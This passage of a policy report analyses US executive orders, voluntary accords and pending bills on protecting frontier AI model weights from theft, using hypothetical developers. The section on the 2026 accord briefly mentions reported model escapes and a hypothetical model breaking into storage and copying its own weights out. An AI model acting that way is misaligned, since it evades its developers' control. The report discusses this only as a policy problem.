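The test also measures only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. H.R. 3919, the playbook bill, would have covered models that posed either danger.

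### Why the order's security conditions do not protect weights in general

The order makes the government's access to covered models "subject to appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" and other requirements. These conditions apply to the government's access and are probably meant to reassure developers that officials will not leak or misuse an unreleased model. They do not tell developers how to guard the copies they keep.

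Suppose Larkfield finishes training its successor model on 1 March and plans to give it to trusted partners on 1 June. The 30 days of government access would start on 2 May at the earliest. For the 62 days before that, the order would place no conditions on the finished weights on Larkfield's servers. A thief who could send out 100 megabits a second could copy them in less than two days. From 2 May, the conditions would apply to the government's access, not to Larkfield's other copies.

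The order also does not define access. If officials sent questions to the model over a secure connection, the weights could stay at Larkfield. If they ran the model on their own machines, that would create another full copy to protect, and an agency holding unreleased models from several developers would be a very attractive target. Strict conditions on cybersecurity and insiders would matter much more in the second case.

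The order's opening section makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the later sections do not turn this into a duty for developers. One of them directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That would cover a hacker who used an AI agent to steal Larkfield's weights, but not an engineer who carried them out on a drive, although other criminal laws might.

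The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This limits what agencies can do under the order, but it does not stop Congress from requiring licenses or agencies from issuing security rules under other laws.

Congress could still use the NSA's designation in such a rule by requiring developers to protect every covered frontier model against OC4, the class for standard operations of leading state groups. The NSA would then decide which models need the higher level, a decision NIST left to developers. But developers can now avoid designation by not requesting it, so the rule would have to make the test compulsory or treat untested models as covered until the NSA decided otherwise. It would also have to require protection before the test, because a thief could copy a model during the evaluation.

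### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, three days after the deadline, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House. The meeting was meant to end confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Smaller AI companies were unhappy that the government did not publish the resulting framework.

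The framework's text was still private on 9 September, when a coalition of advocates wrote to the president. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praises the administration's wish to advance AI safely but urges it to publish the framework and develop it transparently. The coalition objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

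Secrecy is a particular problem for companies that did not attend the August meeting. If Ashdown was not there, it may not know how long the test takes, what it would have to hand over or how officials would protect its model. And if Larkfield advertises that it takes part in the federal framework, its customers cannot tell whether this involves serious security conditions or a short nondisclosure agreement.

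The government has a good reason to keep the test secret, and perhaps the details of where and how it stores models, but not the whole framework. Officials could publish the steps, time limits and general security conditions, and keep the rest in a classified annex. The Commerce Department already published its security conditions for stored weights in the 2025 export rule.

### NSPM-11's offer to developers

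On 5 June, three days after the order, President Trump signed a memorandum on how the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies should adopt AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not mention model weights, but four of its tasks could affect their security.

| Task | Who leads | Deadline | Whose systems it would help |
|---|---|---|---|
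| A roadmap for computing, with high-security AI facilities and a test range | The president's science adviser and budget director | 3 September | National security agencies |
| Partnerships to secure the most advanced American AI | Pentagon, Energy Department, Director of National Intelligence, and the NSA through its AI Security Center | 3 October | Willing companies |
| A strategy and guidance with baseline AI security practices | Director of National Intelligence, Pentagon and NSA | 3 October | National security agencies |
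| Standard test methods, including for high-security AI systems | Pentagon, through the NSA, and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | National security agencies |

The partnerships matter most for commercial weights. Agencies may share threat intelligence, run joint test attacks, and help vet staff and improve data center security. They may also support security research that companies can't do alone and provide the kind of technical help that military suppliers receive. The memorandum specifically includes protection from distillation.

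Some of this help is hard to get elsewhere. Larkfield can hire a firm to attack its network, but it can't check an engineer's name against classified records. NSPM-11 gives the government a way to offer companies the help that SL5 would probably require. Ashdown could also accept the offer because, unlike the intelligence-sharing program in the Senate's bill for fiscal year 2027, it is open to companies without government customers.

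Larkfield may not want a partnership, though. A developer that plans its security only against criminals has little reason to ask the NSA for help against foreign spies, so the partnerships may mostly attract companies that already take the threat seriously. The memorandum also sets no minimum level of help, so a partnership could be anything from an occasional briefing to a permanent team working on Larkfield's security. It also would not require Larkfield to fix the weaknesses that the agencies found.

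The baseline practices and test methods apply to the "national security enterprise", which includes the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and other agencies that use national security systems or have a national security role. The practices are a common minimum for these agencies, and the memorandum does not divide them into levels. They could still affect developers. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) expects the memorandum's principles to become requirements in government contracts. The Pentagon could also reuse the practices and tests in the contractor framework that section 1513 requires, so Larkfield would not have to prepare for two sets of rules.

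The White House memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act inconsistently with its policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors, and waivers may last at most a year. One policy is to use rigorous security measures to assure the appropriate confidentiality of AI systems. An agency might argue that a supplier with persistently poor security violates this policy. The supplier could answer that the policy governs agencies' conduct and does not define how a company must store its weights. The agency's argument would be much easier to win if the contract contained a specific security requirement.

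### How NSPM-11 could create more copies to guard

Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that military missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum suggests contract clauses or other means. An agency could run its own copy of the model, which Larkfield could not switch off remotely. This would make sense in a war, but the agency would then have to protect a full set of weights.

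The memorandum also orders agencies to start exchanges of data and models that are accessible from several secure networks. Distributing full weights through these exchanges would go against RAND's advice to keep copies on few systems, and would let a thief obtain the weights from any one of the networks. The agencies could limit the number of copies by letting most users query a central one and giving separate copies only to units that must keep working without a connection.

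Speed is another source of tension. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to review and update their purchasing processes by 3 October so that they could bring in the most advanced models quickly. An agency can install a model in a few days if a suitable secure facility exists, but building one can take years. The memorandum does not explain whether speed or the secure facility requirement takes priority if a model is ready first.

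### What the October deadlines show

Outsiders can't easily tell what the agencies delivered by 3 October. The test methods and the guidance on baseline practices both had to go to senior White House officials for review before publication, so either could have been delivered on time and still be unpublished. Some of the test methods may also be classified. The agencies did not have to announce their partnerships or publish the computing roadmap.

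The September advisory on distillation and the October practices on AI agents deal with some of the same problems. But both are advice for industry, so neither can replace the guidance and test methods that the memorandum requires for national security agencies. To judge the partnerships, a congressional aide would need to know how many frontier developers have joined, what help each receives and whether that help includes staff vetting.

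### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, the day of the order renaming AI, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a page of text with a page of signatures. The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains:

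- **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** assesses the controls independently.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

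webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces the accord almost in full, and that text contains no promise about model weights, theft or insiders. It mentions cybersecurity as one of the areas in which companies should monitor what their models can do. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that companies must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This wording concerns models breaking out, after companies had reported such escapes that summer.

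The two problems overlap in one case. If a model broke into Larkfield's storage and copied its own weights to an outside server, it would be accessing a system in an unintended way, so the controls should prevent it. The controls would not cover a foreign spy who copied the same files.

The president called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks saw it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

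Wheeler's objection applies strongly to model weights. Larkfield could sign the accord, leave weight theft out of its controls, and still receive a clean report, because the auditor checks whether the controls operate as the company intended. Larkfield could also choose to include weight security, and the auditor and the board committee would then examine it. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord into law. If Congress did so, it could add protection against theft to the list of controls, which would bring it under the audits and board oversight. Congress would still have to decide which attackers the controls must stop.

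### The promise on weights in 2023

The voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023 did cover model weights. Seven companies made them in July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more followed in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, according to a copy of the government's fact sheet at Longterm Wiki. Of the six companies in the 2026 accord, all except xAI had made the earlier commitments.

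The companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. They would limit access to people whose jobs required it, run a program to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an appropriately secure environment. The commitments applied to models more powerful than the best available at the time, such as GPT-4.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15, in two rounds | Six |
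| Theft of weights | Security for unreleased weights | No promise |
| Insiders | Limited access and a detection program | No promise |
| Outside scrutiny | Testing of models before release | Audits of the company's controls |
| Board oversight | No promise | An independent committee |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

The 2023 promise was still vague. The insider program only had to match the protection a company gave its other valuable secrets, so a company with weak protection for all of them could still keep the promise. Like many phrases in federal guidance, "appropriately secure" does not specify which attacker to defend against. Each company could also decide whose jobs required access.

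The accord provides better oversight than the 2023 promise on weights, which required no audit. It calls for an outside evaluator and a board committee. A stronger agreement could combine that oversight with the earlier promise. It would also benefit from including Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023 but not in 2026, because cloud providers like them can hold copies of other developers' weights.

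The Biden administration called the companies' voluntary commitments a "bridge to government action". They were meant to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. In October 2023, the administration issued Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report on model weights. Revoking the order did not cancel the commitments, but it ended the reports that would have shown the government what the companies were doing.

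### The six questions

The accord gets a no on weights, so the table leaves it out.

| Question | Action Plan | Order 14409 | NSPM-11 | 2023 commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Weights | Partial: "AI innovations" | Partial: access to models | Partial: "cutting-edge AI technologies" | Yes, if unreleased |
| 2. Scope | Partial: "leading" developers | Partial: a classified threshold | Partial: the most advanced American AI | Partial: models beyond the best of 2023 |
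| 3. Attacker | Partial: the most capable states, for government data centers | No | Partial: distillers and unspecified adversaries | Partial: insiders, with no stated resources |
| 4. Levels | No | No: the designation brings no level of protection | No | No |
| 5. Compliance | No | No: left to the framework | Partial: test methods for national security agencies | No |
| 6. Binds | Nobody | Partial: only agencies | Partial: agencies, and contractors if contracts adopt its terms | Nobody |

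## Bills that would bind frontier developers without a government contract

A statute could require Larkfield to protect its weights whether or not it works for the Pentagon or signs a voluntary accord. Members of Congress have written several bills that would regulate frontier developers directly, but none is law. Three were active in early December 2026: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

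The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, contains the most specific duty to secure weights. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The details below come from the July text, H.R. 9925 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and the revision may not keep the same clauses.

### How the bills compare

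A dash marks a point that a reader should check in the bill's own text.

| Bill | Who or what it covers | Duty to secure weights | Who writes the standard or tests | Attacker or level | Penalty | Timetable | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Models above 10^26 operations; many duties also depend on the developer's revenue and spending | Yes, through the developer's own framework | The developer, above a minimum from the Commerce Department | Neither | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Minimum in 180 days, frameworks in a year | In House committees; Trahan has revised it |
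| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | — | A Commerce Department regulator | — | No release without approval | — | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | — | The government | — | Blocked release; liability to third parties | Most measures after 18 months | Discussion draft |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | — | None in the committee's summary | — | None in the summary | None in the summary | — | Introduced in the House |
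| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Models above 10^26 operations | No, but the Energy Department can ask for the weights | The Energy Department | Neither | At least $1 million a day | Testing program in 90 days | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (S. 5061) | Models with dangerous capabilities | —, but the NSA gets the weights | A board at NIST | — | At least $100,000 a day | Weights due 21 days before release | Introduced in the Senate |
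| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | Frontier models | — | A new office in the Commerce Department | — | — | — | Expired in January 2025 |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three pending bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and would set no binding federal safety standards.

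The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then the discussion draft. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might also look at how a company guards its weights. Models would have to meet government safety standards, which could include protection levels for weights if they treated theft as a safety problem. Most of the draft would take effect 18 months after enactment, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

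A regulator's power to block a release does little to prevent theft. Suppose the regulator refuses to approve Larkfield's successor model because it is too good at designing pathogens. Larkfield still has the finished weights on its servers, and a foreign state that wants the model can get it only by stealing it. A licensing law therefore needs a security rule that covers both models under review and models the regulator has rejected.

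H.R. 9363 may require little of developers, despite having "security" in its name. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* summarizes the bill as an effort to identify and reduce risks, improve coordination between government and industry, and promote secure AI. The bill should be counted as regulation only if its text places a duty on companies.

The idea of a Commerce Department regulator predates the 2026 bills. The Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, whose sponsors included Angus King and Maggie Hassan, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the department. The bill expired when the 118th Congress ended, weeks after it was introduced.

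### The weight clause in the FRONTIER Act

The July text would require a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer uses cybersecurity "to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer".

This would apply to Larkfield's weights in all three data centers, with or without a Pentagon contract. It could also apply to the unreleased successor, which section 1513 probably would not cover. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and "made available or used" in interstate or foreign commerce. The successor might meet both conditions before release if Larkfield uses it for its own work. It is less clear whether the bill would cover the model during training.

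Distillation fits the clause badly because it transfers no weights. Insider theft fits better, since an engineer who sells the weights transfers them without authorization. But vetting staff isn't obviously "cybersecurity", so a framework that omitted it might still comply.

The clause leaves the required strength of the security to section 3(b), which would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks". The requirements must address every item on the list, including weights. On a broad reading, the Under Secretary could require every framework to protect weights against attacks in RAND's OC4 class, which covers the standard operations of leading state groups. On a narrow reading, the Under Secretary could prescribe only which topics a framework has to discuss.

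The sponsors' summary gives some support to the narrow reading. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow", and a developer challenging a strict rule would surely quote that word. Congress could settle the matter by stating in the bill that the minimum requirements may specify how capable an attacker the framework must withstand.

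Without such a rule, Larkfield could promise in its framework to "limit outgoing transfers" and set the limit at 10 gigabits a second, which would barely delay a thief. The bill requires a yearly independent audit, but Larkfield would pass because the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework.

### Reporting a theft within 72 hours

The bill counts unauthorized access to model weights, and their modification or exfiltration, as a "critical safety incident". Every frontier developer, large or small, would have to report such an incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe it happened.

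In the earlier example, a thief copied Larkfield's weights between six on Friday evening and two on Sunday afternoon. If staff found the evidence at nine on Monday morning, the report would be due by nine on Thursday, nearly four days after the copy was complete. The report could still help other developers if the department warned them about the thief's methods. But the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the theft, so a company with poor monitoring might never have to file a report.

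The words "unauthorized access" also create an odd incentive to authorize more people. If Larkfield allows only 20 people to open the files, an employee who opens them without permission causes a reportable incident, even if the files never leave the company. If Larkfield authorizes 2,000 people, the same employee is probably among them, so the access isn't reportable. Regulators comparing companies by their number of incidents would have to account for how widely each company grants access.

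Developers may redact cybersecurity details from the frameworks they publish, but must send the department the full versions. The Under Secretary would then hold a description of how each large developer guards its weights, the same kind of file that worried BIS in 2024. The bill requires the Under Secretary to restrict access to incident and risk reports to people who need them, but this protection doesn't cover the unredacted frameworks, because it applies to reports submitted "under this subsection" and developers submit the frameworks under a different one. The drafters could fix this by extending the protection to everything the department receives.

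### Grading oversight by company size

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill's requirements as tiered by developer size. The tiers are cumulative, and the money is counted over the previous 36 months, including that of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Test | Main duties that affect weights |
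|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Report theft or unauthorized access |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Framework and yearly audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending | Assessment by a licensed outside organization at least every six months |

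These levels of oversight do not require a richer company to withstand a stronger attacker, and they can miss dangerous models. Suppose Ashdown has spent $8 billion in three years on a model more capable than Larkfield's but has not yet sold anything. With no revenue, it is not a large frontier developer, so the weight clause does not apply to it, even though a foreign intelligence service would be interested in the model regardless of Ashdown's sales.

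Only developers in the top tier get an outside judgment on whether their framework is good enough. The assessor must decide whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of several things, such as helping to make a weapon.

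The definition includes risks from how a developer stores its models. An assessor could therefore object to weak security if theft might lead to a biological attack. But if the theft would likely help a foreign state catch up with American developers, it would probably not count as catastrophic, however much it mattered to national security.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately. One continuing violation could cost $365 million a year, or about 11 percent of yearly AI spending for a company that had just reached the top tier's $10 billion threshold. A company that followed its framework but still had its weights stolen would not have violated the framework requirement. This encourages honest reporting of thefts, but also gives developers some reason to include only the required commitments in their frameworks.

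The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Raising it would keep smaller developers exempt as training runs grow. But as algorithms improve, equally dangerous models will eventually need fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and only Congress could bring them back into scope.

To address the lack of public information about developers' security, an earlier draft would instead have had the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examine the measures protecting AI model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Such an audit would not bind developers, but legislators could learn from it how far current practice falls short of a security level they were considering.

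### The bill that one senator stopped

On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, tried to get the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act through the Senate without a recorded vote. The bill would require reviews of AI models. This shortcut, called unanimous consent, works only if no senator objects. Republican Ted Cruz did, and Warner planned to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

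Warner's earlier bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act, is the best public guide to his approach to security, although the September bill may differ. The earlier bill defines a frontier model as any model that performs at a high level, or could be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026). Unlike a computing threshold, this definition would cover a small model with dangerous skills, but a developer could dispute whether its model qualifies. A board at NIST would write the tests for deciding.

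PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) explains that developers would have to give the NSA a covered model's weights and details of how to run the model at least 21 days before release. A company that failed to comply would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available.

The NSA would then share what it learned but could not order a company to fix anything. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". Like the early access under Order 14409, the checkpoint comes too late to protect a finished model already stored on the developer's servers.

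Handing over the model would create another full copy to guard. The NSA is probably better at guarding secrets than any AI company, but a single break-in there could expose every developer's unreleased model. A bill could reduce this risk by letting officials test the model on the developer's machines, or by requiring the agency to delete its copy after a fixed time.

Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require frontier developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program, which could request their model weights. In September 2026, the sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

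### Put a level in the statute, or tell an agency to write one

The bills all let an agency, a board or the developers themselves decide what security is adequate, instead of setting a protection level for model weights in the statute.

There are good reasons to leave the details to an agency, which can use classified intelligence about attackers and revise a rule without an act of Congress. The July FRONTIER text would require the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements every year. Congress, by comparison, took from June to December 2025 to turn a proposed AI security playbook into a short duty to publish guidance. A statute that fixed a yearly cap on outgoing data could also be wrong from the start, given how sharply RAND's experts disagreed about such caps.

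Many supporters of regulation mainly want the government to set the standard. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media asked Senate leaders in September 2026 for a law that would "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. A security level set in the statute or an agency rule with real penalties would meet that demand, but a framework that the developer writes for itself would not.

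The Institute for Law & AI said an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act "should not be passed", but a similar bill with "somewhat stronger federal authorities" and less interference with state laws would be an excellent first step. The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the draft. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute, called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but said it still had flaws.

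Industry critics objected to the amount of oversight. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements". Setting a security level in the statute might answer part of this complaint, because a company that knows exactly which attacker it must withstand can plan for one test. That level would also be harder to negotiate down.

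The main argument for putting more in the statute is that an agency may act late, weakly or not at all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers release them anyway if it missed a deadline. The institute argues that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The center's small budget makes that a real concern. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the July bill, similarly criticizes the provisions for the Under Secretary's office.

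The Pentagon's framework under section 1513 still has no deadline or public draft, which supports the worry. The FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline is an improvement, but the July text sets no default level to apply if the Under Secretary misses that deadline.

Congress could describe the attacker in the statute and let an agency choose the security measures, because a description such as "100 people, $10 million and a year" should stay useful longer than a list of controls. Adding one sentence to section 3(b) of the July text would be enough, such as this invented example: "The minimum requirements shall protect nonpublic model weights against a team of 100 with $10 million, one year and an ordinary employee's credentials, and shall apply until the Under Secretary sets a higher level." An agency would still have to define what counts as passing.

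*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November policy proposal, comes closer to graded levels than the July FRONTIER text does. It would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and several other agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each, with stronger protections for riskier models. The agencies would publish the levels and safeguards within six months. The proposal bases this approach on the government's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories.

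The proposed levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Like NIST's baselines, they would be graded by harm rather than by attacker, so the agencies could easily define five hazard levels that all require only "strong access controls". Legislators who adopt the idea should also require each level to specify the kind of attacker it is meant to stop.

A third approach would let courts set the standard. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If the duty covered weight security, judges would decide after a theft whether a developer had taken reasonable precautions. A developer would then have a reason to exceed the minimum, but would learn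 how much security the duty required only after its weights were stolen and it lost a lawsuit. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the bipartisan talks had stalled.

### What the November 2026 elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. All the pending bills expire when the current Congress ends that month, so sponsors will have to reintroduce even the FRONTIER Act under a new number. They can change the text when they do, which makes the next few weeks a good time to propose a clause on attackers or levels.

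Democratic committee chairs will be able to schedule hearings and votes on these bills. Cruz will no longer chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles much AI legislation, but he or any other senator can still block a request for unanimous consent. Most bills also need 60 Senate votes to end debate.

Republican support will therefore still matter. By early December, the SAFE AI Act was the only one of the three live bills with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Obernolte had long wanted federal law to override state AI laws, and the July FRONTIER Act would have done so in part. None of the live bills overrides stronger state laws, so their sponsors now have less to offer Republicans who share his view.

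President Trump would also have to sign any bill, unless two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto. In September he still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He might accept a security rule more easily than a licensing law, because his AI Action Plan calls for protecting American developers from theft.

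## Checking whether a developer meets a weight security standard

If a law required Larkfield to protect its weights against a team of 100 people with $10 million and a year, an assessor would have to check whether it did, preferably before a real attack. The assessor could read the company's documents, inspect its data centers, monitor its systems over time, or hire a team to attack them. The first three methods mostly show that a control exists, while a test attack shows what happens when somebody tries to get past it.

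### What each kind of evidence can show

Take the limit Larkfield set for its training center, which lets 100 gigabytes a year leave and relies on hardware to enforce this.

| Evidence | What the assessor learns about the limit | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written evidence | Larkfield has chosen a limit and described how it works | The engineers may have built something else |
| Inspection | The hardware is in place on the connections the inspector examined | There may be a connection the inspector missed |
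| Continuous monitoring | How much data left each day, and whether anyone changed the settings | Sensors miss other connections, and an intruder may alter the records |
| Test attack | Whether a particular team could get the weights out | A better team might have succeeded |

Inspection can occasionally establish a limit that applies to every attacker. If a 25-kilobit-per-second connection is the only way out, copying the full weights takes 20 years, however skilled the attacker. But the assessor has to establish that there is no other way out, and a strong attacker will look for one.

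If a test attack succeeds, Larkfield doesn't meet the standard, but if the attack fails, Larkfield may only have been lucky. If a real operation had an even chance of stealing the weights, an equally good test team would fail half the time. Larkfield would survive five independent tests only about 3 percent of the time, but at one test a year, that would take five years. The assessor should therefore record how far the testers got, because defeating three of SL4's four layers of security is a warning even if the fourth holds.

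### Why SL5 is the hardest level to check

Commercial test attacks typically take two to three months, but the operations that SL5 is meant to stop can last years, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025; RR-A4159-1), RAND's study of ways to make AI developers comply with security standards. Government tests can be longer or more realistic. CISA's testers once spent eight months imitating a sophisticated state attacker against a single civilian agency, and some Pentagon teams use classified intelligence to copy the methods of countries such as China and Russia. Even eight months is shorter than the year RAND allows for an OC4 operation, and RAND allows more time for OC5.

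Secrecy makes the problem worse. A commercial team doesn't know a leading state's unpublished techniques. A government team might know them but be unable to tell Larkfield how it got in. It might also hold back its best methods to avoid exposing them. NSPM-11 ordered standard methods for testing high-security AI systems, but those methods are for national security agencies.

Testers are also scarce. Mitch and colleagues report staff shortages and heavy demand within the Pentagon, and CISA lost testers in early 2025. Developers may also not want officials on their networks. The study suggests starting with "purple team" exercises, where testers work openly with the company's own defenders. These exercises are good for finding gaps, but they can't show whether the defenders would have noticed a real intruder.

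An assessor could test SL5's eight layers separately by starting the testers inside each one in turn. This would show how strong each layer is, but not whether the layers are independent, so it could miss a single flaw that lets an attacker through several of them.

### Lessons from other industries

Mitch and colleagues interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. They also reviewed US security schemes for chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear reactors, health records, payment cards, cloud services, defense information and classified work. They count seven schemes but list these eight. Few of the interviewees currently worked at AI companies, and there was too little public data to show which scheme produces the best security, so the study's lessons are more about getting companies to comply than about stopping spies.

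Companies' own declarations of compliance are unreliable. When health officials began auditing a sample of organizations, they found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Pentagon found similar problems among its contractors before it created CMMC.

Outside checks also fail if the checkers have too few people or poor tools. The health department's investigative staff fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point numbered 60, while complaints and breaches rose. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. Staffing should be easier for frontier AI because there are few developers to check.

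Missing standards may be harder to fix. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures that RAND listed for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards. Several of the measures had no detailed standard, including monitoring of how people use the weights, the four independent layers, and test attacks that try to extract the weights. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about the same developer.

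### RAND's four options

The study sketches three compliance schemes and a looser form of cooperation.

| Option | Who takes part | Who checks | Level of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government enforcement | Developers of high-risk models, by law | A Commerce Department agency, with NSA or CISA test attacks | Roughly SL3 and SL4 for the largest models |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want agencies to use their models | Accredited firms, then a FedRAMP office | SL1–3, SL4 or SL5, depending on the data |
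| Industry certification | Volunteers | Outside auditors, then a committee of the industry's consortium | Set by the consortium |
| Self-regulation with closer cooperation | Volunteers | Nobody, though agencies could offer test attacks | Chosen by each developer |

Government enforcement has the widest reach. The agency could inspect sites, protect whistleblowers and halt training, and fines for critical failures would start at $10 million. The study calls this plan SAFE-AI, but it is separate from the SAFE AI Act, whose resident evaluators could do some of the same checking. The plan could burden developers heavily, and officials may lack the expertise to keep its rules current. The plan also caps fines at a share of revenue, such as 2 percent, so if Ashdown had no sales, it would pay nothing and the power to halt training would matter much more than the fines.

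Authorization for federal use could start sooner, because the White House budget office and the purchasing regulators could create it without a new statute. But, as with section 1513, a developer can avoid it by giving up federal customers. It also bases the required protection on how sensitive the government's data is. If an agency used Larkfield's model only for personnel records, the lowest tier would apply, even though a thief would get the same weights at any tier. The top tier, by contrast, requires SL5, which RAND thought nobody could reach in 2024, so it might be years before any developer qualifies.

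An industry consortium would know which measures work and could update its standards quickly. But it would be tempted to keep them lenient so that companies join, and it would have to be willing to publish its own members' failures. The power industry tried voluntary standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them, and in 2005 Congress gave the industry's standards body the authority to penalize violations.

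Closer cooperation imposes no burden, and NSPM-11 already offers much of the help that the study suggests, including staff vetting. A similar screening program for chemical plants found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. But a company with poor security may never ask for this help, which is also a weakness of NSPM-11's partnerships.

Mitch and colleagues rate the likely security as high for enforcement, low for self-regulation, and in between for the other two options. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and they leave policymakers to choose an option based on how dangerous they think frontier AI is. Enforcement looks clearly best for stopping a leading state group, because it is the only option under which a developer cannot decline the test.

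### FedRAMP and facility clearances

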